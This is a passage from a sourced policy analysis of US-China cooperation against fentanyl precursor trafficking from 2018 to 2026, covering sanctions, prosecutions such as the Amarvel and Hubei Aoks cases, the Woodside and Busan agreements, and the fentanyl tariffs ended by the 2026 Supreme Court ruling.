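Prosecutions were another problem. Brookings reported in 2022 that China had not acted since 2018 on American indictments of Chinese traffickers or on intelligence about them. That may be slightly too sweeping, because the Congressional Research Service records joint investigations that ended in Chinese prison sentences in 2019 and 2021. The 2019 case, against the Hebei ring, began in 2017. Two sets of sentences would still be few for a trade of this size. In 2018 prosecutors in Cleveland indicted two leaders of the Zheng organisation, whom they accused of shipping fentanyl variants and 250 other drugs from Shanghai to 37 American states. In January 2021 the Zhengs were still free and trading in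 China and Mexico.

In September 2019, the month Jim Carroll went to Beijing to ask for more joint investigations, the office of China's NNCC itself described cooperation on investigating and prosecuting fentanyl cases as "extremely limited".

American investigators particularly needed help with money laundering. In a common arrangement, a courier in the United States collects a dealer's dollars and gives them to a Chinese merchant who is also in the country. The merchant then moves the same value in Chinese currency between two accounts in China. No money crosses the border, so much of the evidence is in Chinese bank records. US authorities arrested Xianbing Gan, a Chinese national based in Chicago, in November 2018, and the Department of Homeland Security estimated that his operation had laundered between $25 million and $65 million for a cartel. The DEA said it had informally asked Chinese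 officials for help several times and received none. China's Foreign Ministry first told Reuters that the Americans had not asked, and later said that the account holders were legitimate businesses. A court convicted Gan in March 2020 without Chinese help.

Both governments had some part in the failure. They have had a mutual legal assistance agreement since 2000, and the State Department acknowledged that many requests from both sides remained unfulfilled.

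American officials also wanted China to adopt know-your-customer rules, which require chemical sellers to verify buyers' identities, refuse sales to likely traffickers and report suspicious orders. Such rules can cover chemicals that are not on any control list, so regulators would not have to identify each new substitute before acting. In November 2021 the Biden administration asked Beijing to monitor the production and sale of precursors more aggressively and track their final users, according to the news site Semafor. It also asked China to use an international coding system that would make shipments easier to trace.

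### Beijing's reply

In September 2021 the Chinese embassy in Washington said that China had not found "any scheduled precursor chemicals trafficked to Mexico" and that Mexico had not reported seizing any (Global Times, *Chinese embassy says the root cause of US' fentanyl abuse is itself*, 2021). Even if true, the statement left out most of what Washington was complaining about, because China had not scheduled 4-AP and the other substitutes.

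Chinese officials argued that they could not punish sales that their law allowed. Liu Pengyu, the embassy's spokesperson, told Semafor that steel can be used for cars and for guns, and that "you cannot ban steel just because you ban firearms". In September 2022 the ambassador, Qin Gang, said that a know-your-customer system "far exceeds U.N. obligations", according to VOA. The embassy also said that the importing country's government has a legal duty to keep imported goods out of illicit use, as CGTN (2023), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported. China likewise told Mexico that Mexican customs should stop the chemicals, according to Felbab-Brown (2022).

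The legal difficulty was real. Baldwin ran the China section at DEA headquarters from 2014 to 2020. In *What Will It Take for the US and China to Slow Fentanyl*, he recalls a joint case in 2003 in which American and Chinese police broke up a heroin network with ties to Fujian province. Both forces could act because heroin was illegal in the two countries. Many fentanyl precursors, by contrast, are in what he calls a legal grey area.

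But the steel analogy doesn't fit 4-AP if that chemical had no legitimate use, because China could then have banned it without harming any honest manufacturer. The analogy also leaves out what the seller knows. A government can allow steel sales and still prosecute a dealer who sells to someone he knows is making illegal guns. Many Chinese sellers were advertising to Mexican traffickers, so proving what they knew might not have been very hard. The Chinese government could have prosecuted such sellers, changing the law first if necessary.

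Beijing had also done more to help other countries. After years of rejecting criticism over methamphetamine precursors, China strengthened its controls and even intercepted shipments of some non-scheduled chemicals, according to Brookings. A joint task force it set up with Australia in 2015 seized large shipments of methamphetamine and led to arrests in both countries. So Chinese police could do more about non-scheduled chemicals than the embassy suggested, at least when their leaders wanted them to.

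Weak administration probably explains part of the remaining gap. The journalist Ben Westhoff told the US-China commission in 2019 that China's "clumsy, understaffed bureaucracy" struggled to control the chemical industry, and that some local officials were corrupt. This might account for missed inspections and slow searches. It poorly explains the delay in controlling 4-AP, because that step needed a decision by ministries in Beijing rather than thousands of factory visits.

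### The sanction on the police laboratory

On 22 May 2020 the US Commerce Department announced that it would add nine Chinese bodies to its Entity List of foreign bodies to which exports need a licence. They were eight companies and the Institute of Forensic Science, which belongs to the Ministry of Public Security, as does the NNCC. The department accused all nine of complicity in the repression of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, citing mass arbitrary detention, forced labour and high-technology surveillance, and none of its reasons concerned drugs.

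The rule took effect on 5 June. Anyone sending the institute goods covered by American export regulations now needed a licence, and officials would presume against granting one except for a few items, which they would judge case by case. Under the rule (Federal Register, 2020), a committee drawn from several departments can add a foreign body to the list by majority vote but can remove one only unanimously, which made the sanction easier to impose than to give up in a later negotiation.

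Chinese officials complained that Washington had sanctioned the people who were helping it. They said the measure also covered the National Narcotics Laboratory, although the rule names only the institute and two aliases. According to VOA, they claimed the measure had "seriously affected" the laboratory's identification of fentanyl substances and "greatly affected China's goodwill". The loss of goodwill was probably the larger problem. The measure could plausibly have hindered the laboratory, since identifying new compounds takes specialised equipment. But that would not explain why China also stopped exchanging real-time reports of suspicious shipments through the International Narcotics Control Board for about three years, because those reports don't depend on American laboratory equipment.

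American officials told Semafor that Chinese cooperation began to deteriorate severely after the sanction. The timing fits, but Baldwin points out that in the same months COVID-19 disrupted ordinary contact between the two police forces and the wider relationship was getting worse. Cooperation on investigations had also been limited before 2020, as the NNCC's own remark of September 2019 suggests. The sanction seems to have turned a weak arrangement into an openly disputed one, and it gave Beijing a specific complaint that Washington could resolve.

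Chinese diplomats made that complaint often. In August 2021 the Foreign Ministry said that the United States "cannot harm China's interests while expecting China to cooperate unconditionally", as Jorgic (2021) reported for Reuters. When the two sides met in Beijing on 28 March 2022, China responded to the American requests of the previous November by asking Washington to lift the sanctions on the institute and the laboratory, tone down its public criticism, and schedule all fentanyl-related substances permanently, as China had done.

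The first request would have meant easing a human rights penalty in return for help with drugs. The last was awkward for the Americans because their own class-wide control was still temporary and the administration was asking Congress to make it permanent. The two sides could not agree, and the institute stayed on the list until November 2023.

### The suspension of August 2022

US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022. Beijing, which claims the island as its territory, had strongly opposed the trip. On 5 August it announced eight countermeasures, listed in its foreign ministry's *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). It cancelled talks between theatre commanders, talks on defence policy and meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended climate talks, the return of illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, and cooperation against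 transnational crime and drugs.

Drug investigations therefore lost more than counternarcotics cooperation. An American prosecutor seeking Chinese bank records would have needed the legal assistance channel, and a case against a smuggling network could fall under cooperation on transnational crime.

Gupta said Beijing was using the visit as a "pretext to step back from cooperation". He had a point, since cooperation had been failing for two years and the Chinese government had already tied it to the forensic institute. But the list also suggests that fentanyl was not the main target. Beijing withdrew from a range of contacts at once, including military ones meant to prevent accidents at sea, which were clearly in China's interest too. Beijing probably included drug cooperation because Washington valued it and giving it up would do Beijing little harm at home.

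China's drug laws stayed in force during the suspension, including the class-wide control of 2019 and the controls on NPP and ANPP. The suspension's clearest effect may have been delay. China controlled NPP and ANPP less than a year after the UN voted on them in 2017. It took about 29 months to control 4-AP and the two chemicals listed with it, and the suspension covered 15 of those months. It took about 16 months to control the next two precursors, which the UN listed in March 2024, after cooperation had resumed. China was slowest in the case that overlapped the suspension, but three cases are too few to prove that the suspension caused the delay, and China was slower in the third case than in the first even with talks under way.

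### What Washington did alone in 2023

The Biden administration had no working channel to Beijing, so it relied on measures that did not need Chinese consent. On 14 April 2023 the Treasury sanctioned two Chinese companies and four Chinese nationals, whom it accused of supplying precursors to Mexican cartels. On 30 May it sanctioned another seven entities and six people in China, whom it accused of making and selling pill presses and moulds for counterfeit tablets. China's Foreign Ministry called the May sanctions "unreasonable" and warned that they could create "obstacles" to further cooperation, Mycroft reported in the South China Morning Post.

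These sanctions freeze assets under American jurisdiction, bar Americans from dealing with the people named and ban those people from entering the country. The United States had used them sparingly before, putting only five Chinese nationals and two Chinese entities on its list of foreign drug kingpins from 2000 to 2016. By February 2024 the Treasury had sanctioned more than 65 people and firms in mainland China and Hong Kong over fentanyl and two drugs often mixed with it, according to the Congressional Research Service. A small seller who has no American assets and takes payment in cryptocurrency may not lose much from being listed, though a bank or a large chemical company would have more to lose.

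In June 2023 the Justice Department indicted eight Chinese nationals and four companies, according to *Chinese exec gets 25 years for fentanyl trafficking in US court* in The Sun (Malaysia), though the Congressional Research Service counts three companies. In September the department indicted eight more companies and 12 of their executives. That month Biden also added China to the official US list of major drug-producing and drug-transit countries, citing its role in making precursors. The administration had also sought help from other countries, launching a global coalition against synthetic drugs in July.

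### The Amarvel case

Hubei Amarvel Biotech, a chemical company in Wuhan, was among those indicted in June. It advertised precursors online as a "Mexico hot sale" and posted documents showing shipments to Culiacán. In November 2022 a DEA informant posing as a Mexican trafficker contacted one of its sales representatives and wrote that he was making fentanyl. The representative replied "i know". Amarvel then sent about a kilogram each of two fentanyl precursors to New York, along with a chemical used to make methamphetamine.

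In March 2023 the company's principal executive, Qingzhou Wang, and its marketing manager, Yiyi Chen, flew to Bangkok to meet a second informant, who played the first one's boss. After he told them that several of his American customers had died, they sold him about 210 kilograms of precursors, which the DEA collected from a warehouse near Los Angeles in May. In June they travelled to Fiji to discuss an order of several tons. Fiji expelled them on 8 June and the DEA arrested them, according to the Justice Department.

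A New York jury convicted Wang and Chen on 3 February 2025 of conspiring to import a fentanyl precursor and to launder money. It also convicted Wang of importing that precursor and the methamphetamine chemical. But it acquitted both of conspiring to make and distribute fentanyl itself, according to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Chemical Company Executives Convicted*. The judge sentenced Chen to 15 years on 22 August 2025 and Wang to 25 years on 18 September, according to the department's *Two Chinese Chemical Company Executives Sentenced To 25 And 15 Years* (2025).

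The fentanyl precursor in the convictions was 1-boc-4-AP (also called boc-4-AP), which the UN commission had voted to control in March 2022. Amarvel shipped it to New York after the UN decision took effect but well before China controlled it. Under Beijing's argument about unlisted chemicals, the sale was not in itself an offence in China. In New York, prosecutors had to prove that Wang and Chen knew, or had reasonable cause to believe, that their buyer would turn the chemical into fentanyl. Amarvel also offered to disguise its shipments as dog food, nuts or motor oil. Such false labels would presumably have given Chinese customs officers grounds to act even if the chemical was legal.

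The Chinese government objected to the case rather than treating it as help with a criminal company. On 24 June 2023 a Foreign Ministry spokesperson condemned American "long-arm jurisdiction" and demanded that Washington release the detained Chinese nationals and lift its sanctions on Chinese drug-enforcement institutions, Global Times reported. Yu Haibin of the NNCC accused the United States of "smearing and suppressing China", according to the South China Morning Post's *China says US fentanyl sanctions are 'smears and suppression'*. He spoke days after the two governments apparently agreed to work together on the problem.

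The United States could arrest Wang and Chen only because they had left China. American agents also seized 12 websites and about $900,000 in cryptocurrency connected to the business, but they could not close a company in Wuhan. In 2024, a year after Amarvel was indicted, Reuters reporters investigating the trade bought precursors from it. They went to its registered address, an office tower in Wuhan, and found another company in the room. The building's managers said Amarvel had never rented space there.

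## The Woodside deal of 2023

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met on 15 November 2023 at the Filoli estate in Woodside, California, and agreed to resume cooperation against drugs, fifteen months after Beijing had suspended it. They agreed to set up a working group so that officials and police from the two countries would meet regularly. According to Biden's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), they also restored the military contacts that Beijing had cut in 2022 and promised government talks on the risks of AI.

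The readout set no target for reducing shipments, named no chemicals and gave no deadlines. Biden promised more to reporters. In *The President's News Conference in Woodside, California* (2023), he said the two countries were acting to "significantly reduce the flow of precursor chemicals and pill presses" to the Western Hemisphere. When a reporter asked whether he trusted Xi, he replied "trust but verify". According to the Indian news site ThePrint, a senior American official said China would go directly after specific companies making fentanyl precursors.

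### Taking the police laboratory off the list

When a US Senate delegation raised fentanyl in Beijing in October 2023, before the deal, Chinese officials expressed sympathy for the victims. But China refused to discuss cooperation until Washington lifted its sanctions on the Ministry of Public Security's Institute of Forensic Science, Moritsugu (2024) reported for AP in *U.S. and China commit to tackling fentanyl trafficking*.

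The US Commerce Department removed the institute from its Entity List on 16 November, the day after the summit. The rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List Removal* (2023), deleted only that entry, so it gave no relief to the eight Chinese companies that Washington had sanctioned alongside the institute in 2020. The bureau did not claim in the rule that the institute had changed its conduct in Xinjiang.

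State Department spokesperson Matthew Miller publicly explained the decision, calling the listing "a barrier to achieving cooperation" and saying the administration had to make "tough decisions", according to Ching (2023), in *US Lifts Sanctions on Chinese Institute to Seek Fentanyl Cooperation*. Rayhan Asat, a Uyghur human rights lawyer, told Ching that fentanyl was a grave concern but so was the treatment of the Uyghurs. Her objection is hard to answer because Washington had imposed the sanction over human rights and lifted it to get China's help with fentanyl.

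VOA's *China-US fentanyl agreement restarts stalled cooperative fight against deadly drug* (2023) described the delisting as a US concession in exchange for a Chinese crackdown on precursor makers. Chinese commentators avoided calling it an exchange. In *US removes Chinese institutions from 'Entity List' over narcotics*, the Global Times reporter Yu (2023) quoted Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences as saying that Washington was acting to "rectify its past errors". This implied that the sanction had been a mistake and that China owed nothing for its removal.

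After Beijing scheduled all fentanyl-type drugs in 2019, it had to wait for a tariff cut that it expected but neither government had put in writing. In 2023 it asked for something specific and got it within a day. Washington also kept some leverage, because it could relist the institute more easily than it had delisted it.

### A warning to Chinese exporters

On the day of the delisting, the office of China's National Narcotics Control Commission (NNCC) issued a notice to companies and individuals. Xinhua's *China cautions against sale of substances capable of producing narcotics* (2023) says that the notice's 12 articles summarised existing Chinese laws and regulations, so they made nothing newly illegal. The notice spelled out the duties of logistics and delivery firms as well as chemical companies.

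According to the South China Morning Post's *US-China relations*, the commission attached a list of 51 precursors that the United States controlled and urged exporters to be cautious about orders from the United States and Mexico. It gave the same advice to makers of tablet presses. But it also warned companies about "long-arm jurisdiction" and "entrapment" by foreign police who might pursue them for selling unregulated chemicals. A cynical exporter could have read the notice as advice on avoiding American agents, since five months earlier American prosecutors had announced charges against Amarvel's executives, whom DEA informants had lured into selling precursors.

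Still, the notice went beyond the Chinese embassy's old position that the importing country was responsible for keeping legal chemicals out of drug laboratories. The commission now told Chinese sellers to consider what a customer might do with a chemical and whether the customer's country controlled it. American officials had wanted know-your-customer rules for the same purpose, but unlike the notice, those would have been binding.

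The White House expected a lot from the notice. Its *Biden-Harris Administration Continues Progress on Fight Against Global Illicit Drug Trafficking* (2023) claimed that a similar notice in 2019 had led to "a drastic reduction in seizures" of fentanyl shipments from China. The comparison is weak because in 2019 China had also just outlawed the whole class of drugs that those sellers were shipping, whereas in November 2023 many of the precursors were still legal to sell.

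The White House also said that some Chinese pharmaceutical companies, which it did not name, had stopped operating and lost access to international payment accounts. It added that at the start of November, China had begun reporting suspicious shipments to the International Narcotics Control Board's database again, for the first time in nearly three years. The reporting resumed two weeks before the summit, while the institute was still under sanctions, so the two governments had probably settled much of the exchange before their presidents met.

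### Why Beijing wanted a calmer relationship

In testimony to a House committee, Vanda Felbab-Brown argued that China had changed its position mainly to stabilise its relationship with Washington, which had deteriorated over Taiwan, spying, military alliances and Russia's war in Ukraine (Brookings, 2024). China's economy had slowed since the pandemic, and the rivalry was putting further strain on it. Both governments wanted to stop relations from getting worse, and drugs were one of several subjects on which they could show progress. At Woodside, Xi presented cooperation as one of two options open to the two countries, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023).

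Felbab-Brown also credits American pressure. China's reputation as a strict drug enforcer suffered in 2023 when China stayed out of Washington's new coalition against synthetic drugs, which nearly 100 countries joined. It suffered again that year when Biden added China to the American list of major drug producers. The United States denied visas to Chinese officials and executives. New indictments showed suppliers knowingly selling to Mexican cartels, which made it harder for Beijing to say that the suppliers were ordinary chemical traders.

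The wish for calm probably explains more of the timing than pressure over fentanyl does. Beijing had suspended drug cooperation in August 2022 along with military and climate contacts, and many of these resumed together at Woodside. If pressure over fentanyl had been decisive, China might have moved on drugs alone. The pressure may have had more influence on what Beijing offered in the drug agreement, such as action on pill presses.

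### The Working Group and the promises of 2024

The Counternarcotics Working Group first met in Beijing on 30 January 2024. Jennifer Daskal, a deputy homeland security adviser at the White House, led the American delegation. The Biden White House's 2024 *Readout of the U.S.-PRC Bilateral Counternarcotics Working Group Inaugural Meeting* lists officials from Homeland Security, Justice, State, the Treasury and the White House drug policy office. The two sides discussed police cooperation, precursors, pill presses, money laundering and regular exchanges of information.

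Wang Xiaohong, China's minister of public security, said they had agreed on a work plan. Daskal told Moritsugu that "we need to see the results and we need to see action". She said shipments of precursors from China had already fallen somewhat since the summit. Even if she was right, ten weeks is too short to tell a lasting decline from ordinary variation, especially in a trade only partly visible to officials.

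The Beijing meetings did produce some promises that Washington had long failed to get. According to the Brookings testimony, China agreed to control exports of pill presses, a step it had resisted for years to protect its commercial interests. It also agreed to cooperate against money laundering, and representatives of Chinese banks, including the Bank of China, attended side meetings. American court cases had shown that launderers for Mexican cartels used that bank.

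Chinese banks would find it difficult to spot payments for precursors even if they tried. Fentanyl is so potent that its ingredients are cheap, and Felbab-Brown estimates that all the precursors for synthetic opioids may be worth only tens of millions of dollars. Instead of cash, some cartels pay in Mexican wildlife, such as the swim bladder of the totoaba, a protected fish. Banks would have a better chance of finding the much larger sums dealers earn from the drugs, though Chinese networks often move that money without international transfers.

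China's ability to remove advertisements was less in doubt. According to Chinese government figures that Liu cites, by June 2024 officials had taken down or blocked over 140,000 illegal advertisements and ordered 14 online platforms to correct their practices or close. Nobody outside the government has verified these numbers. In 2019 and 2020, China had also shut down websites selling precursors, but the trade continued because sellers can easily post new advertisements.

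In April 2024 China added 24 substances to a list of precursors that exporters needed a special licence to send to certain countries. China Daily's *Control of precursor chemical exports tightened* later reported that these countries were Myanmar, Laos and Afghanistan. China therefore already had a legal tool for restricting exports to drug-producing regions and was using it near its own borders, but did not apply it to North America until November 2025.

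Senior officials from the two countries held another Working Group meeting around the end of July. They discussed money laundering, police cooperation and faster scheduling of precursors, according to the White House. In early August China announced controls on seven chemicals, to take effect on 1 September. Three were the fentanyl precursors that the UN had voted to control in 2022: 4-AP, 1-boc-4-AP and norfentanyl.

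### Overdue controls and new commitments

The White House called the new controls "a valuable step forward". They were useful because Chinese police could now charge people for unlicensed sales of those chemicals. But the 1988 Convention already required China to control the three fentanyl precursors among them, and China did so 21 months late. According to the Congressional Research Service, China did not fully comply on fentanyl precursors until June 2025, when it finished scheduling all those under international control. So for the rest of Biden's term, Washington was still asking China for some controls that the Convention already required.

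Other steps restored earlier cooperation. China resumed reporting suspicious shipments and, according to American officials, began acting on their intelligence about Chinese drug networks. In November 2024, police and customs officials from the two countries met separately in Shanghai to discuss drug intelligence. DEA's *Tenth Bilateral Drug Intelligence Working Group in Shanghai, China* (2024) says that this group had not met since 2018, so some of the cooperation restored after Woodside had lapsed long before Pelosi went to Taiwan.

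The promises on pill presses and money laundering came closest to new commitments. Under the 1988 Convention, states agree to prevent the diversion of drug-making equipment but choose their own measures, so a specific promise to control exports would add to that obligation. China also scheduled xylazine, a veterinary sedative that dealers mix with fentanyl. These steps were stronger evidence of a change in Chinese policy than the three overdue listings, but the value of the pill-press and laundering promises depended on what officials did afterwards.

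### The Hubei Aoks case

Hubei Aoks Bio-Tech, a chemical company in Wuhan, exported to at least 100 countries. American prosecutors accused it of selling 11 kilograms of fentanyl precursors and two kilograms of xylazine to an undercover agent in the United States between November 2016 and November 2023. It labelled the goods as furniture parts, vases and makeup. According to the DEA's *China-Based Chemical Company, Its Director and Senior Employees Indicted* (2024), the company said that fentanyl precursors were most popular in Mexico and that the profit there was worth the risk. It sold them in 25-kilogram drums, each enough for 10 million pills.

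American charges against other Chinese companies had already made the sellers nervous. In October 2023, a month before Woodside, the saleswoman Yajing Li told the agent that "now we are very sensitive to American customers", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese chemical manufacturer is targeted by federal prosecutors* (2024). This is some evidence that the indictments deterred sellers from dealing with Americans. But they may have done little to reduce the main trade, with cartels in Mexico, because it carried much less risk of meeting an American agent.

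A grand jury in Los Angeles indicted the company, its director Xuening Gao and three senior employees on 10 May 2024, and the court unsealed the indictment in September. In mid-October the US attorney, Martin Estrada, said that all four people were in China and had not been arrested. He said he hoped the Chinese government would help, and that fentanyl was reaching people in China too. Official Chinese drug figures give little support to the idea that domestic fentanyl use was an important motive for China.

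On 7 November the Justice Department announced that China's Ministry of Public Security had dissolved the company and arrested all four. The ministry had reported this to the department after what it called its own parallel investigation. The department thanked the ministry for its "assistance and coordinated efforts".

This was a large change from June 2023, when China's Foreign Ministry responded to the Amarvel indictment by demanding that Washington release the people it had detained. Unlike Amarvel's executives, the Hubei Aoks defendants had stayed in China, where the United States could not arrest them without Chinese help. The case shows that Chinese police could find and arrest named suppliers when China's leaders wanted cooperation with Washington to succeed.

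The case is weaker evidence that China had changed its approach to unlisted chemicals. Two of the substances in the indictment, xylazine and a non-fentanyl precursor, were unlisted in China during the American investigation. But the indictment also covered several other chemicals and false labelling, and the American announcement did not say which Chinese laws the four had broken. Chinese police may have relied on offences unrelated to the unlisted substances. A prosecution over unlisted chemicals alone would have been a better test of the embassy's claim that China could not punish such sales.

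The arrests also did not establish how the case would end. In June 2026, Liu cited only the reported arrests and the company's dissolution, and warned against treating the case as proof of systematic enforcement. The arrests probably mattered more than the dissolution, because people in this business can register another company. American prosecutors linked the director and one of his colleagues to several chemical firms, including one that had sold fentanyl to Americans as early as 2015.

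In October 2024, prosecutors in Florida charged eight other Chinese companies and eight individuals with trying to import or sell synthetic opioids and precursors. Five of the indictments included money laundering. The DEA's *China-Based Chemical Manufacturing Companies and Employees Indicted for Alleged Fentanyl Manufacturing* acknowledges the Ministry of Public Security's efforts and says that five of the companies were no longer operating. It reports no arrests and does not explain why the five had stopped. Anne Milgram, the head of the DEA, also thanked China for scheduling piperidone. She seems to have been mistaken or premature, because China's control of 4-piperidone did not take effect until July 2025.

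Guangzhou Tengyue Chemical was one of the three companies not on the list of those that had stopped. American prosecutors charged it again in September 2025, and the Treasury sanctioned it and two of its representatives, according to the Justice Department's *Grand Jury Indicts 3 US Citizens, 22 Chinese Nationals* (2025). One of the representatives, Xiaojun Huang, had been a defendant in the Florida case. So China's cooperation in 2024 reached some of the companies Washington had named, but apparently not all.

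### Fewer American agents in China

While the two governments were rebuilding their contacts, the DEA was cutting its presence in China. In September 2024 Milgram told staff that the agency would close its offices in Shanghai and Guangzhou, which Beijing had not allowed it to open until 2020, and keep those in Beijing and Hong Kong. According to ABC News' *DEA closing 2 offices in China*, she wrote that the agency was closing them to focus its "limited and strained resources" where they could save the most American lives. The agency also planned to close a dozen offices elsewhere, out of 93 worldwide.

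The agency gave no public explanation, so it is unclear how much the decision reflected disappointment with China. The worldwide cuts suggest that money was a large part of the reason. But Milgram was choosing which offices to keep, and she evidently thought agents could do more good elsewhere than in two major Chinese commercial centres. The closures were awkward because the US government was asking Beijing for more investigations, and fewer American officers would be nearby to pursue them. Police contact continued, including at the Shanghai intelligence meeting two months later.

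### Judging a reversible agreement

Felbab-Brown called the Woodside deal a diplomatic breakthrough, but said in April 2024 that the extent and durability of the cooperation were still uncertain. She proposed judging China by whether it acted on American intelligence, shared its own, prosecuted suppliers, monitored its chemical industry consistently and adopted know-your-customer laws. Chinese officials were already warning that they could not deliver many arrests and prosecutions, and still said they lacked laws to punish sales of non-scheduled precursors. She argued in the Brookings testimony that a state with such extensive police powers could strengthen the law or bring charges such as conspiracy and fraud.

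By Liu's standards, China made progress in 2024, mostly on matters that outsiders find hard to check. The Chinese government later claimed that it had exchanged information with the United States more than one hundred times since the start of the year. Liu says American public statements lack the detail to verify this claim or to judge what the exchanges achieved. She calls this the Biden approach's "measurement problem". The Working Group may have improved communication, but Congress could not tell from its published statements whether China was regularly refusing licences, closing firms or disrupting money laundering.

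The State Department, which had more information than the public, was still dissatisfied. In its March 2025 report, it called Chinese enforcement "uneven and opaque" and said there was "significant room" for more cooperation, especially on precursor production. By then Donald Trump was back in office and had imposed tariffs over China's alleged failures on fentanyl, so the department had a political reason to be critical. But its judgement fits the cases from 2024, in which Chinese police arrested everyone named in one indictment while a company named in another apparently stayed in business.

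Felbab-Brown expected China to keep treating drug cooperation as something it could trade for other goals, which left the arrangement vulnerable to the next dispute. The chemical controls of September 2024 would probably survive one, as the 2019 law had survived the suspension of 2022. But the Ministry of Public Security could stop answering American tips at any time, without repealing a law or announcing anything.

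## Tariffs and export licences, 2025–2026

On 1 February 2025, Donald Trump ordered an additional 10 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, citing Beijing's alleged failure to stop precursor suppliers and money launderers. In March he doubled it to 20 per cent. Fentanyl was the stated reason for the tariff, whereas at the Buenos Aires dinner in 2018 it had been one item in a bargain mostly about trade.

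American importers paid the fentanyl tariff on most Chinese goods, including toys and machinery, but it did not apply to a broker in Wuhan who sent mislabelled drums of precursors to Mexico. It could reduce the precursor trade only if it pushed the Chinese government to act against such brokers. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of the wider trade war. Between February and April 2025, Trump issued five emergency orders over fentanyl and trade imbalances, with tariffs of up to 125 per cent, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's summary, *Supreme Court Invalidates President Trump's Tariffs*.

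Trump also ended duty-free entry for low-value parcels from China, on the grounds that traffickers used them, and later extended the change to all countries. This addressed smuggling more directly than the tariffs did, but its most obvious target, parcels of finished fentanyl from China, had almost disappeared about six years earlier, in 2019.

China's foreign minister criticised Washington for answering goodwill with tariffs, according to ABC News' *China expands export control on drug precursors ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The Congressional Research Service reports that Beijing also said the tariffs had "dealt a heavy blow" to cooperation on drugs. Even so, China kept tightening its drug laws. In June 2025 it announced controls on the last two fentanyl precursors on the international list, and also placed the nitazenes under class-wide control.

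On 16 July 2025, Trump signed the HALT Fentanyl Act, which permanently placed all fentanyl-related substances in schedule I (Yates, *China's Role in the Fentanyl Crisis*, House subcommittee testimony, 2026). Chinese officials had asked for exactly this in March 2022. Congress had been considering permanent control since Biden's presidency, so the timing may have had little to do with Beijing, but the act removed a Chinese grievance without hurting the United States diplomatically.

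### The bargain in Busan

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Trump agreed to cut the fentanyl tariff from 20 per cent to 10. In return, according to the White House, China would stop shipping some chemicals to North America and tightly restrict exports of others to every country.

China acted within weeks. In November the Ministry of Commerce and four other agencies began requiring a special licence to export 13 chemicals to the United States, Mexico or Canada, the first time China had applied this kind of licence to North America. The NNCC also issued a notice warning companies not to let chemicals and equipment reach drug makers.

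China's licensing rules fell somewhat short of the halt in shipments that the White House described, because an exporter with a permit can still send the goods. Licensing is sensible for chemicals with legal uses, and the White House may simply have overstated what it does. The promise about the rest of the world is harder to match to China's actions. None of the export controls that the Congressional Research Service lists since the Busan meeting applies to all destinations. Scheduled precursors do need an export permit for every destination, but that rule predates the meeting.

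Trump kept half of the tariff. In 2023 the Biden administration had taken China's police laboratory off the Entity List the day after the Woodside summit, so it gave up its main concession before it could see what China would do. Trump could offer to remove the remaining 10 per cent in return for further steps, or raise the tariff again if China did too little. Less than four months later he lost the remaining tariff through no decision of his own.

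### The Supreme Court ruling and the duties that followed

Trump had based the fentanyl tariff on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 statute that lets a president "regulate" imports during a declared national emergency. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the statute does not authorise tariffs (Hickey, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*, Lawfare, 2026). The president was claiming that the words "regulate" and "importation" let him tax any product from any country, at any rate and for any length of time, but Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that those words "cannot bear such weight".

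Trump ended the tariffs that day. His order, *Ending Certain Tariff Actions* (Federal Register, 2026), lists the February 2025 order on Chinese opioids among those whose duties "shall no longer be in effect". Customs officers stopped collecting the duties at midnight on 24 February, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Ending Collection of International Emergency Economic Powers Act Duties* (2026). The national emergency over Chinese fentanyl suppliers stayed in force, as did all non-tariff measures under it. A separate order kept duty-free entry for parcels suspended.

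The two official documents show that the fentanyl tariff had ended by May 2026, but some newspapers wrote as though it had survived. The Spokesman-Review's *China restricts chemical exports to U.S. in fentanyl crackdown*, from 22 May 2026, says the United States "keeps a 10% tariff" that it first imposed to punish Beijing over fentanyl. The 10 per cent duty on Chinese goods that month was actually a surcharge on imports from all countries. Trump had imposed it under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows temporary tariffs of up to 15 per cent to deal with serious balance-of-payments deficits. The two tariffs were easy to confuse because they had the same rate and the surcharge took effect at 12:01 a.m. on 24 February, according to EY's *US implements global 10 percent import tariff under Section 122* (2026), one minute after the fentanyl tariff ended.

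Chinese exporters still gained from the ruling. Their goods had also faced a separate 10 per cent "reciprocal" tariff under the same emergency statute, according to a trade-services notice, *US ends IEEPA tariffs including fentanyl and reciprocal duties* (2026). The Court removed both tariffs, and a 10 per cent tariff replaced the combined 20 per cent.

When the surcharge expired on 24 July, the administration replaced it with tariffs under Section 301 of the same act, which allows duties against unfair trade practices. *Trump Administration Implements Replacement Tariffs Covering Most U.S. Imports* (Townsend, Lo and colleagues, 2026) explains that these tariffs followed an investigation into whether other countries ban goods made with forced labour, and that the rate for China was 12.5 per cent. In late November the administration proposed a further Section 301 duty over excess industrial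 capacity, at 20 per cent for China, the highest rate for any country. According to News India Times (2026), this duty would replace the forced-labour duty where the new rate was higher, and would be added to the 25 per cent tariffs that some Chinese technology and industrial goods have faced since 2018.

| Start | Extra duty on most Chinese goods | Legal basis | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
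| February 2025 | 10% | Emergency-powers act | Fentanyl |
| March 2025 | 20% | Emergency-powers act | Fentanyl |
| After Busan, late 2025 | 10% | Emergency-powers act | Fentanyl |
| 24 February 2026 | 10% (all countries) | Section 122 | Balance of payments |
| 24 July 2026 | 12.5% | Section 301 | Forced labour |
| Proposed, November 2026 | 20% | Section 301 | Excess capacity |

The table leaves out the reciprocal tariff and older duties on particular goods.

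The United States halved its fentanyl tariff on China in exchange for export licences, and an American court later struck down the rest without any further concession from Beijing. Since February 2026, no American tariff on China has had fentanyl as its legal basis. Trump can still threaten other tariffs, and Beijing has reason to care about them because the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. But he no longer has a tariff that he could lift specifically in return for more Chinese action on precursors.

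### Eighteen chemicals and three destinations

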